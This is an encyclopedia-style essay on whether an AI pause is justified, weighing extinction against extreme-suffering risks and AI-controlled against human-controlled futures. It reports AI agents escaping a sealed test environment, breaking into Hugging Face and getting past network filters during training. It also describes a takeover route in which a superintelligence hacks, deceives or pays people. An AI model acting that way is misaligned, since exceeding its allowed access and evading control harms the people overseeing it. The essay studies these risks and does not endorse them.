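# Moral urgency and worst-case AI risks: how extinction and extreme suffering bear on the case for a pause

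## Two ways of sorting the worst outcomes, and the call for a pause

An AI pause is a halt to the development of more capable artificial intelligence, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Campaigners have called for one since at least 2023, mostly arguing that advanced AI might kill everyone. Some philosophers worry at least as much about a future in which people or other sentient beings stay alive but suffer on an enormous scale. Either disaster could happen because AI systems escaped human control, or because humans kept control and used it badly. Whether a pause is a good response depends heavily on which of these possibilities it is meant to prevent, and people debating AI in public often don't specify which they mean.

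### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Because that work includes AI research, many people expect progress to speed up sharply as AI approaches this level. Barten, director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, and Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, set out the reasoning in a 2023 essay. An AI as good as human researchers could improve AI, the improved system could do the same job better, and nobody has established where the loop would end. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer.

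*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes alignment as the work of making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". A system could have one of these properties without the other. It might do good things while resisting correction, or obey perfectly and carry out a terrible order. Barten and Meindertsma maintain that the leading laboratories do not expect to control a superintelligence, and hope instead to give it values that will lead it to act well unsupervised. They also ask whose values those would be, since the head of OpenAI and a textile worker in Bangladesh may want very different things from it.

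Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die. S-risk (suffering risk) is the chance of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history, though researchers have proposed several more technical definitions.

Barten and Meindertsma describe the best-known route from loss of control to extinction, which does not require a hostile AI. A superintelligence pursues a goal that a malicious person gave it, that its designers thought through badly, or that training corrupted. It achieves that goal by hacking computers, deceiving people or paying them. Humans then die out as a side effect, much as animal species die out when people expand farming and industry.

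### The ordinary case for a pause

The usual argument for a pause is that work on AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, is moving faster than work on understanding and controlling those systems. If the gap keeps growing, the argument goes, developers will at some point build something they cannot control, so capabilities work should wait until safety work has caught up. Barten and Meindertsma add a crucial premise: people normally make technology safe by trial and error, but the first uncontrolled superintelligence may leave no chance to try again. Without that premise, the lag would be a familiar regulatory problem, like the decades when cars were on the roads before seat belts were common.

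The claim that safety lags has official support. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, wrote in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "no reliable evidence" shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also said it remained highly uncertain whether capabilities would outrun oversight.

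In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they escaped a sealed test environment through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, as Business Standard recounts in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that a group of more capable agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

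It is less clear how anyone would use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason, since the models of that period were too weak to show how a dangerous one would behave. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology in bacteria. He now believes that another year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

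Yet Amodei (2026) does not want a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. The lag argument supports giving safety work more time relative to capabilities, but people who accept all of its premises can still disagree about whether that calls for a full stop.

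### Vinding's essay

In *Thoughts on AI pause* (June 2024), the philosopher Magnus Vinding takes the lag argument to be the main motive for wanting a pause. Vinding then asks separately whether a pause would do good, whether it is politically achievable, and whether, even if both are true, pursuing it would be a worse use of effort than the alternatives. Those alternatives are worst-case AI safety, which is work aimed specifically at avoiding the very worst outcomes, and persuading people to give s-risks a higher priority.

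Vinding considers it highly uncertain that any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, both from the standpoint of virtually all impartial value systems and from one centred on suffering. He thinks most advocates of a pause are overconfident. He gives little argument for his doubt himself, and refers readers to Nora Belrose's essay "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" for a detailed critical case.

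He writes, however, that he is "by no means opposed" to advocating a pause, and that a person could reasonably conclude it is worth doing, depending on their values and their reading of the facts. He himself thinks such advocacy is unlikely to be among the best ways to reduce future suffering.

Vinding also objects to the terms of the debate, much of which, he says, comes down to "doom vs. non-doom". In this framing, humanity either loses control of AI and goes extinct, which is bad, or keeps control, which is good, and a person's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to the bad outcome. Vinding grants that this simplicity may be useful in campaigning, but he thinks it fails as a description, even as a first approximation, because futures under human control carry s-risks too, and it is unclear whether those risks are smaller. He points to writing on human moral failings, and to competitive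 pressures that would probably persist whoever was in charge.

He also cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, who gives a 52 percent probability that human-controlled AGI would in expectation result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can.) This is one person's judgement about which would be worse. Someone could think either is almost equally likely to be worse and still believe the difference between them is vast.

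Vinding agrees with pause advocates that there is "a massive moral urgency" in preventing horrific AI-controlled outcomes, in which AI systems that humans can no longer correct or overrule decide what happens. He thinks it is about equally urgent to prevent horrific human-controlled outcomes, in which some or all humans still direct what advanced AI does, because he does not find humanity's present course reassuring about either. Given this parity claim, he doubts that pushing for a pause is the best way to reduce these risks overall.

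Even if we don't know which of two dangers is greater, one could be much greater, and a fair average over that uncertainty need not rate them equally. Vinding also compares the dangers in terms of suffering, and the comparison may differ for someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction. If a pause lowered both dangers, equal urgency would support it. Equal urgency would weaken the case only if a pause mainly reduced the danger from AI-controlled futures, or increased the danger from human-controlled ones.

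### Crossing the two divisions

Vinding divides the worst outcomes by who is in control. The other common division is by what happens, extinction or extreme suffering. Combining these divisions gives the four cells below. The example of AI-controlled extinction follows Barten and Meindertsma, while the other three are illustrations, not claims about likelihood.

| | AI-controlled outcome | Human-controlled outcome |
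|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | A superintelligence pushes some goal to its limit, and everyone dies as a side effect. | A government at war has its obedient AI design a pathogen, which spreads out of hand and kills everyone, the government included. |
| **Extreme suffering** | An AI that nobody can overrule runs trillions of simulated minds as experiments, and those minds feel pain. | People in full command of their AI use it to carry intensive animal farming to many other planets. |

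The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. "Control" has to refer to the period when the disaster happens, since no human controls anything after extinction. A human may also start a disaster that belongs in the left-hand column, for example by giving a malicious goal to a superintelligence that nobody can then stop. The rows also overlap, because an AI that had killed every human could go on to create minds that suffer. The table covers only worst cases, and a future under AI control might be good if the AI had good values.

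Confusing the two divisions leads to mistakes. A common one is to argue that because losing control could kill everyone, keeping control is safe. This uses a risk in the top left cell to rule out every outcome in the right-hand column, where people keep control. The same mistake can affect judgements about research. A method that made AI reliably obedient would make the outcomes in the left-hand column less likely, but it would also give more power to whoever gives the orders.

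Tomasik's figure is about suffering, so it would be the opposite error to conclude from its near-even split that it hardly matters whether AI escapes human control. Someone who fully accepted the figure could still think an AI takeover is the most likely way for humanity to go extinct, and want to prevent it for that reason alone.

Even p(doom) is ambiguous in this way. The campaign group PauseAI lists p(doom) estimates and describes them as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which would include the wartime pathogen in the table. In the view Vinding criticises, doom means that humanity loses control and goes extinct, which would exclude the pathogen. Neither definition covers a future in which humans survive amid vast suffering, so someone who mainly fears that future could sincerely report a low p(doom) and still be very frightened.

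### Brief pauses, conditional pauses, slowdowns and bans

The word "pause" also covers several policies. Supporters of a brief pause fix its length in advance. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalls in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A fixed period suits a definite job, such as repairing a security flaw, but it may end before an open-ended job like alignment is finished.

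A conditional pause lasts until something specified has happened. Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to prohibit training any model likely to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, until regulators were convinced that going further would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Crossing that line would require, among other things, a decisive solution to the technical alignment problem. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so a similar rule today would need a different line. The condition can also be political. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centers until legislation safeguards the public from AI's dangers. If the condition is demanding enough, a conditional pause may become a ban without anyone having voted for one.

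Under a slowdown, development continues at a lower rate, so it is not strictly a pause. Amodei's "pacing" is a slowdown. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed pacing, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, although Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Ordinary safety regulation can also slow development, in one country at a time.

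An indefinite ban needs something close to worldwide compliance, and enforcement would probably have to tighten over the years as better hardware and wider knowledge made the forbidden system easier to build. Critics' fear of permanent surveillance is therefore a serious objection to a ban, but a much weaker one to a six-month halt. The complaint that six months is too short to solve alignment does not apply to a ban.

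### Proposals and halts in late 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced it on September 23.

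The sponsors narrowed the bill's central definition between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed humans across "most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) still objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

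In the release, Casar warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which covers both columns of the grid. The harm he describes is mass death, and neither sponsor mentions s-risks in the release. The bill has not become law. In September the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

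Britain is asking for something milder. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", none of which is a pause: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public and is kept from "bad actors". *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Burnham hopes the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. Keeping AI from bad actors addresses part of the human-controlled column, but it offers little protection if the bad actor is a government that signed the compact.

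OpenAI has halted some of its own work twice. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

Then on September 20 an agent in training that was supposed to be cut off from the live internet found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company stopped that run and later suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted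 on October 1 without internet access. These were real pauses, and the September one was explicitly conditional. They show that a leading developer can stop for days or weeks when it has a specific fault to fix. But OpenAI set the conditions itself and decided when it had met them, and its competitors had no obligation to stop.

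## What makes a moral problem urgent

OpenAI had a reason to stop training that week in September, because an agent had just got past its network filters. Vinding's phrase "a massive moral urgency" is harder to pin down. People call a problem urgent when somebody badly needs help or when the time for helping is running out. A man with severe burns needs help both badly and soon, which may be why we use one word for the two. With harms that lie years ahead, the need can be enormous while the deadline is distant, or the reverse. Anyone who wants a pause now therefore has to give evidence about how much time is left.

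### Suffering as a call for help

In a note in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) wrote that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain". He thought promoting happiness was much less urgent than helping people who suffer, and he proposed replacing the utilitarian slogan "maximize happiness" with "minimize suffering". He meant this as one principle of public policy among several, including tolerance and the fight against tyranny. His concern was partly political, as he expected a government that tried to maximise happiness to become a benevolent dictatorship. In another passage, reprinted in *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he described suffering as "a direct moral appeal for help" and denied that the chance to make a contented man happier places any comparable demand on other people. He added that this was not a point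 for rational argument.

Metzinger's *Suffering* (2016) comes closer to an explanation. On his account, a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, finds something in that model that it wants to end, and cannot step back from that state. Suffering therefore comes with what he calls an "urgency of change". Happy people seldom wish as strongly to be happier, and Metzinger suspects that much of what we call happiness is relief from wanting things to change. He thinks this difference lies behind the common intuition that helping a sufferer is more urgent than cheering up someone already content.

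That explains why suffering feels urgent to the sufferer, but it doesn't settle what duties other people have. Boredom also comes with a faint wish for change, and Metzinger believes that such mild states fill most of human life. In a small pilot study at his university in Mainz, a server texted philosophy students at ten random moments a day for a week, and they judged only about 31 percent of the sampled moments worth reliving. He treats the result as exploratory. But if a felt wish for change were enough to create a moral emergency, most of an ordinary student's week would count as one, so intensity must matter a good deal.

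Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguished subjective standards of urgency, which are based only on the preferences of the people affected, from objective ones, which are based on something else. His best-known example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The monument may matter more to him than food, but Scanlon denied that this gives strangers as strong a reason to help him build it as to help him eat, even if both kinds of help would burden them equally. He thought that people do judge urgency by objective standards, but he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

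The policy writer Matt Bruenig rejects Scanlon's example as an argument against paying benefits in cash. He thinks the payments are income that belongs to the recipient, and says that if a society objects to monuments, it should ban them for rich and poor alike. Because his objection is about who owns the money, Scanlon's point still applies to a stranger who has one free afternoon and is asked for help by two people.

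Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, relies much more on the sufferer's own judgement. His principle gives total priority to preventing suffering so bad that the sufferer judges, even for a moment, that nothing could outweigh it. One of his examples is Dax Cowart, who was 25 in 1973 when a gas explosion burned two thirds of his skin. Doctors treated him by force for ten months while he asked to die. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and considered his life happy, yet he still wished they had let him die. Vinding refuses to say he was wrong. When the victim cannot make such a judgement, as with an animal, Vinding considers whether the suffering is about as intense as suffering that others have judged impossible to outweigh.

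How urgent extinction seems depends on the standard used. If Popper was right that all moral urgency rests on suffering, a disaster that killed everyone instantly and painlessly would have little moral urgency. An objective standard like Scanlon's could include an interest in staying alive. Knutsson and Vinding note in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics that even views centred on suffering can count death as a harm, for instance because it frustrates a person's wish to go on living.

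### Objections to putting suffering first

Critics often begin with trivial pains. Knutsson and Vinding quote the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who imagined a choice between creating nothing and creating a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one has a brief toothache. Anyone who cares only about minimising suffering must choose to create nothing, which Hurka finds absurd. Knutsson and Vinding answer that rival theories have worse implications in similar invented cases, and that such cases may be a poor guide to real priorities. Their main concern is severe suffering, so the toothache example has little bearing on it. But they also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, and anyone who accepts this more radical idea still has to explain why the happiness of billions counts for nothing.

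A graver objection is that if minimising suffering were the only duty, it would be right to painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth. Knutsson and Vinding reply that many suffering-focused views include rights or rules against killing, and that ordinary total utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to this objection, because it could require killing everyone painfully to make way for happier beings. Metzinger, who assumes that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, worries that a robot built on that assumption might quietly prepare to exterminate all sentient life on ethical grounds. Such an AI would bring about AI-controlled extinction out of something like compassion, so he wants engineers to take no unnecessary risks until philosophers have settled the underlying theory.

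Vinding also considers objections to the idea that some suffering cannot be outweighed. One is that a person in ecstasy might judge that the moment outweighs any agony, just as a person in agony judges that nothing could outweigh it. Vinding admits that these judgements contradict each other, and he sides with whoever is worst off. He adds that one can doubt whether such ecstasies exist, whereas the agonies certainly do. Another objection is that saving the most precious person in one's life could be worth an instance of the worst suffering. Vinding asks the reader to suppose that this same person must endure the suffering, and in that case he finds a painless death preferable.

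Vinding's principle implies that a split second of suffering that the victim judges impossible to outweigh is worse than any length of intense suffering that the victim judges bearable. He accepts this awkward consequence in theory, but says that in practice the two kinds of suffering are nearly impossible to tell apart from outside, and that long agony will almost certainly become unbearable at some point.

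People who change their minds also pose a problem for the principle. Cowart never came to think his treatment had been worth it, but another patient might, and the principle would still favour the judgement made in agony. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks what could justify overruling that judgement from any other point of view, including the same person's later one. This is a fair challenge, but a momentary judgement that would deprive someone of forty good years also needs a defence.

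A classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, can explain much of the intuition without any asymmetry. An hour of our time usually does more for someone who is suffering than for someone who is content. Vinding cites a thought experiment by Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino meant to rule this explanation out. A traveller can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to another and give a thousand miserable beings the means to live happily. Many people would help the thousand, though creating the million would produce far more happiness. But the thousand already exist and the million don't, and someone might choose the thousand for that reason alone. Knutsson and Vinding offer a cleaner comparison between relieving people who are starving and giving more intense pleasure to someone whose life already has no problems. They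 find nothing urgent in the extra pleasure, and most readers will probably agree.

A modest asymmetry, on which preventing severe suffering matters more than adding happiness, withstands these objections better than the absolute versions do. But even the absolute versions give no reason to act this year if acting in ten years would do just as well.

### Urgency as a matter of timing

Vinding uses the word in both ways. He writes of the urgency of extreme suffering when he imagines walking past a house where someone is being tortured and needs help, whatever the date. He also calls it urgent to think about the far future. That thinking has a deadline because it has to happen before humans spread beyond Earth, when suffering could grow far beyond its present scale.

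Philosophers have argued for postponing help even to desperate people. Many philosophers believe that moral reasons are no weaker when the people concerned live in the future. In *Should we let people starve*, Moller (2006) argues that this belief, combined with a few fairly weak assumptions, makes it hard to deny that we should let people starve for now. If a donation invested for thirty years would feed three times as many people as the same donation today, for example, that would favour waiting, even though the people starving today need help as much as anyone ever will.

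In the debate over a pause, moral urgency is best understood as the strength of the reason to act now rather than later. A simple formula expresses it:

Urgency = severity × (risk reduction achievable now − risk reduction achievable later)

Severity means how bad the outcome would be. Each risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the same effort, made at that date, would lower the probability of the disaster. The later figure has to allow for the chance that the disaster has already happened by then, or that nobody can prevent it any longer. Two invented problems illustrate the formula.

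| | Severity | Reduction now | Reduction in ten years | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem A** | 100 | 2 points | 2 points | 100 × (0.02 − 0.02) = 0 |
| **Problem B** | 10 | 2 points | 0.5 points | 10 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 0.15 |

Problem A is ten times as bad as problem B, but it can wait. Suppose a charity can afford to work on one problem now and the other in ten years. If it starts with A, it prevents expected harm of 2 now and 0.05 later, or 2.05 in all. If it starts with B, it prevents 0.2 now and 2 later, or 2.2 in all. The difference of 0.15 is B's urgency. A charity that could only ever afford one project should choose A, so low urgency doesn't make a problem unimportant.

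A problem's urgency scales with its severity, but only if waiting would lose something. If A were a million times worse, its urgency would still be zero, because waiting would lose nothing. If B were ten times worse, its urgency would rise from 0.15 to 1.5. People who argue for immediate action therefore need to show how much difference waiting would make, as well as how terrible the outcome would be.

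Acting now can also do less good than acting later. Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 amounts to saying that the same months of halted work would do more good later. His opponents could reply that the political chance to stop might be gone by then. Both claims are about how pausing now differs from pausing later, and people can debate them without first agreeing on how bad extinction would be.

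Suffering that is already happening is nearly always urgent in the timing sense as well, because pain cannot be undone once someone has felt it. This is probably why people so easily confuse the two meanings of urgency. The worst AI outcomes have not happened yet, so people who want to prevent them need another reason to think that waiting is harmful.

### Irreversible choices and option value

One reason a moral problem can be urgent is that some outcomes cannot be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Development is irreversible, whereas preserving the land for now leaves both options open, and people may learn more about its value before deciding. Arrow and Fisher showed that this prospect of learning is a reason to delay development, even for a planner who is not averse to risk. The benefit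 of keeping a choice open until more is known is often called option value, and their version is known as quasi-option value.

Suppose a dam would be worth 16, and the valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability. A planner who must decide today compares 16 with an average of 15 and builds the dam. A planner who can find out the valley's value next year will keep the valley if it is worth 30 and build the dam if it is worth 0, which gives an average of 23. Waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 7 in value.

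Extinction ends every option humans have, because nobody remains to reconsider. Under a permanent bad regime, whether humans or AI systems run it, there may be billions of people who would choose differently but have no means of doing so. The two outcomes may differ greatly in how much suffering they contain, but in both cases nobody can reduce the harm later.

Building a superintelligence that nobody can switch off is like building the dam, which is a real argument for holding back. The argument depends on people learning something useful during the delay and then choosing well. Someone who expects humanity to spread suffering on a vast scale may see little value in keeping its options open. A halt can also close off options, for example if a rival builds the system first or governments keep the surveillance powers they gained to enforce the ban.

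### How long the window may be

The window is the period in which people can still reduce a risk. Evidence about its length changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

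Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks and the most important evidence for the estimate, so outsiders have little of the data behind it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the material could have helped competitors speed up their research. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing, according to Mother Jones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

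Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a successful pause would not prove them wrong.

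The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Then, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but revisions this large suggest leaving a wide margin around any single year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it would fail if the crucial events came later.

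Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which quotes him, calls that early timeline an outlier and notes that many premises behind such warnings are still hotly contested. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that METR's report "is missing too much".

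METR measured the speed of research, and estimating a date for losing control from that takes a good deal of guesswork. Even among people who fear AI takeover, the prevailing view is that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones. There may still be time to act after a forecast milestone arrives, because a company with superhuman AI researchers might be able to stop them. But if a treaty takes three years to negotiate, governments must start three years before they need it.

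Disagreement about dates has a large effect on judgments of urgency. For example, suppose an outcome has a severity of 100 and people can cut its risk by 2 percentage points now. If there is a 40 percent chance that the window closes before they try again, waiting achieves a cut of 1.2 points on average, and the urgency is 0.8. If the chance is 5 percent, waiting achieves 1.9 points and the urgency is 0.1. Two people could therefore agree about how bad the outcome would be and still differ eightfold about how urgent it is. A short window can also matter without being the most likely case, as it does here at 40 percent.

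### Whether both kinds of outcome share a window

Vinding's parity claim is about urgency, so equal severity alone can't support it. The chance to influence AI-controlled outcomes ends when humans lose control. The forecasts for 2027 bear fairly directly on when that could happen, because automated research is the expected route to superintelligence.

Outcomes under human control vary more in how reversible they are. People who took intensive farming to other planets could still be persuaded to stop a century later, though animals would have suffered in the meantime. But a government that used obedient AI as its police and army might no longer need its citizens' cooperation, and it could then make itself permanent. The chance to prevent that would be lost as completely as the chance to prevent an AI takeover. It might also be lost sooner, since a regime could perhaps entrench itself with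 AI well short of superintelligence.

Suppose AI-controlled and human-controlled outcomes both have a severity of 100, and effort today cuts the risk of either by 2 percentage points. If nothing can be done about AI-controlled outcomes later, their urgency is 2. If half the useful work on human-controlled outcomes can wait, their urgency is 1. The two become equally urgent if permanent regimes make up most of the human-controlled danger and could arrive as soon as AI-controlled outcomes. They could also become equally urgent if human-controlled outcomes were twice as severe, or if work on them achieved twice as much both now and later.

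How urgent a problem is also depends on how long it takes to fix. An engineer might repair a security flaw in a week, but changing how a society treats animals, or how seriously it takes s-risks, could take decades. That work may have to begin now even if the outcome it is meant to prevent is fifty years away. This gives Vinding some support for treating human-controlled outcomes as urgent despite their longer window. But it supports starting persuasion and institutional reform early, and a pause would help with those only if people used the added time for them.

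## How bad human extinction would be

Almost everyone agrees that an AI killing all humans would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about how much of the badness lies in the deaths and how much in the absence of people afterwards. Depending on the answer, the severity of extinction can differ by a factor of thousands or more, and the urgency of preventing it changes accordingly.

### Going extinct and being extinct

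Going extinct is the process in which the last people die, and being extinct is the state that follows, in which there are no people. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. Someone may fear a painful death without minding no longer existing, or may dread both. Philosophers hold three main kinds of view about how the process and the state together determine how good or bad extinction would be. These are equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views.

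On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. The empty world afterwards doesn't make it worse, since nobody is there to miss anything. The utilitarian Jan Narveson held this view and concluded that people have no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from Scanlon's theory, on which an act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction imposed nothing on existing people against their will, they would have no grounds for rejecting a principle that allowed it.

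On a further-loss view, the absence of people afterwards is a second reason extinction would be bad, and often a much larger one. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Many who agree with him are thinking of the happiness future people would have had. Others focus instead on different losses. Hans Jonas thought morality itself would vanish with humans, because they are the only known creatures who can take moral responsibility. Samuel Scheffler points to the end of singing, friendship and family celebrations.

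Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity were extinct. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. Some environmentalists agree with his conclusion because of what people do to other species. Nearly all pro-extinctionists reject killing. Benatar accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's motto is "May we live long and die out". The Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged a small group of radicals to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens, is a rare exception.

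A superintelligence could end the species in very different ways, and the views diverge most when nobody suffers.

| | The AI honestly persuades everyone to have no children | The AI kills everyone with drones and pathogens | The AI kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence views** | Not bad | Terrible | Terrible if death harms the person who dies, otherwise not bad |
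| **Further-loss views** | Very bad, because there will be no future generations | Terrible, and the lost future may be the larger part of it | Very bad, even if death harms nobody |
| **Most pro-extinctionist views** | Good | Terrible while it happens, though the empty world is an improvement | Wrong, because it cuts lives short, though the empty world is an improvement |

People who warn about AI usually have a violent extinction in mind, and almost everyone in this debate condemns that. Extinction could involve more suffering than an ordinary disaster with a similar death toll, because people in a crisis comfort each other with the thought that it isn't the end of the world, a comfort the last humans would not have. Scheffler thinks many people who knew the end was near would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value.

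Philosophers also mean different things by "human". Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, biological or not. By such a definition, a superintelligence that killed every member of our species might count as a continuation of humanity. Eight billion people would still be dead, but for someone who mainly mourns the lost future, whether the AI's existence would make up for any of that loss depends on whether the AI is conscious and what its life is like.

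### Parfit's comparison and how other people answer it

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. According to *Derek Parfit*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, his reason was that only the last outcome prevents all future generations from existing, and they make up the vast majority of the people who could ever live.

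With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. To agree with Parfit, one has to think that losing the future is worse than 7.84 billion deaths.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested whether other people share Parfit's judgement. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers classed those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

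The researchers gave this plain version to some of their 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, and altered versions to the rest. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the chance that survivors would recover and go on to a long future. In the utopia version, participants were told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk (the threat of extinction or permanent ruin) the most important cause. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

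| Version | British participants | American participants | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| **Zebras** | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| **Sterilisation** | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| **Reminder** | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| **Utopia** | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

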